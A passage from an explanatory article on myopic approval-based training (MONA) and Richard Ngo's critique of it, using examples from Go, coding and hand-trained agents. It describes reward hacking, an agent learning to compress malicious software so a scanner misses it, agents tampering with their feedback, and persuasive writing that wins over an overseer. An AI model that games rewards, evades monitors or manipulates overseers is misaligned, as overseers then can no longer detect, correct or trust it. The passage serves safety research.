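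The method also loses good plans that the overseer can't foresee. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood its strength only after the game. An overseer who scored each move would probably have marked it down. In Go, where the rules define winning exactly, this would only hurt performance. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling action that leads to a high reward may be either brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

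For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They judged that people could still detect most reward hacking and correct it before it did serious harm, so they advised better monitoring first.

They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary training. Suppose an agent that earns money online starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches the software. If training penalises the agent for each alarm, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless the overseer thought compressing the files was useful.

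### The case against myopic training

Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo as a critic of this approach. In 2020, Ngo argued that myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder without a clear gain in safety. If an agent sends an email, an ordinary overseer can wait for the reply before rewarding the agent, but under myopic training the overseer has to judge the email before anyone answers it. To train AlphaGo this way, the overseer would have had to understand the value of every move.

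Supporters of myopic training reply that someone has to forecast the effects of long plans anyway, because nobody can wait decades to score an action. They would prefer the forecaster to be a human overseer whose judgement they trust, perhaps with help from other models that criticise the agent's proposals. Together, the overseer and these models might know more than the agent. Ngo expected such help to work better when the overseer can also see later outcomes.

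Experiments in which people train agents by hand support both sides. In *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, Knox and Stone found that all six earlier projects they looked at used unusually short horizons. One likely reason is that people give more praise than criticism. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step back. An agent with γ = 1 gains 0.5 every time it goes forward and back, so it never finishes, while an agent with γ = 0 goes forward. In an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone, two-thirds of the trainers created at least one such loop.

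But when the task restarted automatically each time the agent reached the goal, agents with γ = 0.99 learned well. Their trainers could teach them where the goal was instead of every step towards it. This helped the agents cope with changes and find better routes than their trainers knew, an advantage that a myopic learner would lose.

Ngo also pointed out that any approval reward has an ordinary reward that leads a far-sighted learner to the same policy:

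equivalent reward = approval now − γ · (highest approval available in the next state)

Here "approval" means a myopic learner's whole reward for a step. In the coding example, with γ = 1, the equivalent reward is 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6 for varied tests and 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9 for trivial tests. The program then earns 0.7 or 1.0 respectively, so both choices have a return of 0.1 and a far-sighted learner is also indifferent. Ngo concluded that the safety comes from the feedback and that a short horizon adds none by itself.

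The example also shows why the equivalence may have little practical use. To calculate the equivalent reward, the designer has to know how much easier the trivial tests make the next step, and MONA works without that knowledge. Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence also fails if the agent can tamper with the feedback, because a far-sighted agent would then seek out states where it could raise its later rewards, while a myopic one mostly wouldn't. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to discover such tampering by accident during training.

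Supporters also argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in an ordinary reward. The boat-racing agent kept circling because a small flaw in its reward function kept earning it more reward. A person who scored each of the boat's moves would have stopped approving once it began to circle. Ngo replied that someone watching closely enough to do this could also have corrected an ordinary reward.

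His argument about manipulation is harder to answer. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the full text would win readers over to some cause. To score the first paragraph, the overseer has to imagine where the story is going. An overseer who imagines it in enough detail may also be won over, and approve the paragraph for that reason. A vaguer forecast would avoid this, but might be too vague to guide detailed work such as building a rocket.

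The coding experiment is some evidence that vague forecasts can be enough, since the MONA model learned to write better programs even though the overseer ignored coverage. But that task had only two steps, and the second had its own reward. Making a rocket takes thousands of steps, most of which are useful only because of what comes later.

Both sides accept that training on immediate rewards can still produce a model that thinks ahead. When the overseer is far-sighted, the model may have to think ahead to predict what the overseer will approve of. Ngo therefore preferred to add some myopic supervision to mostly far-sighted training.
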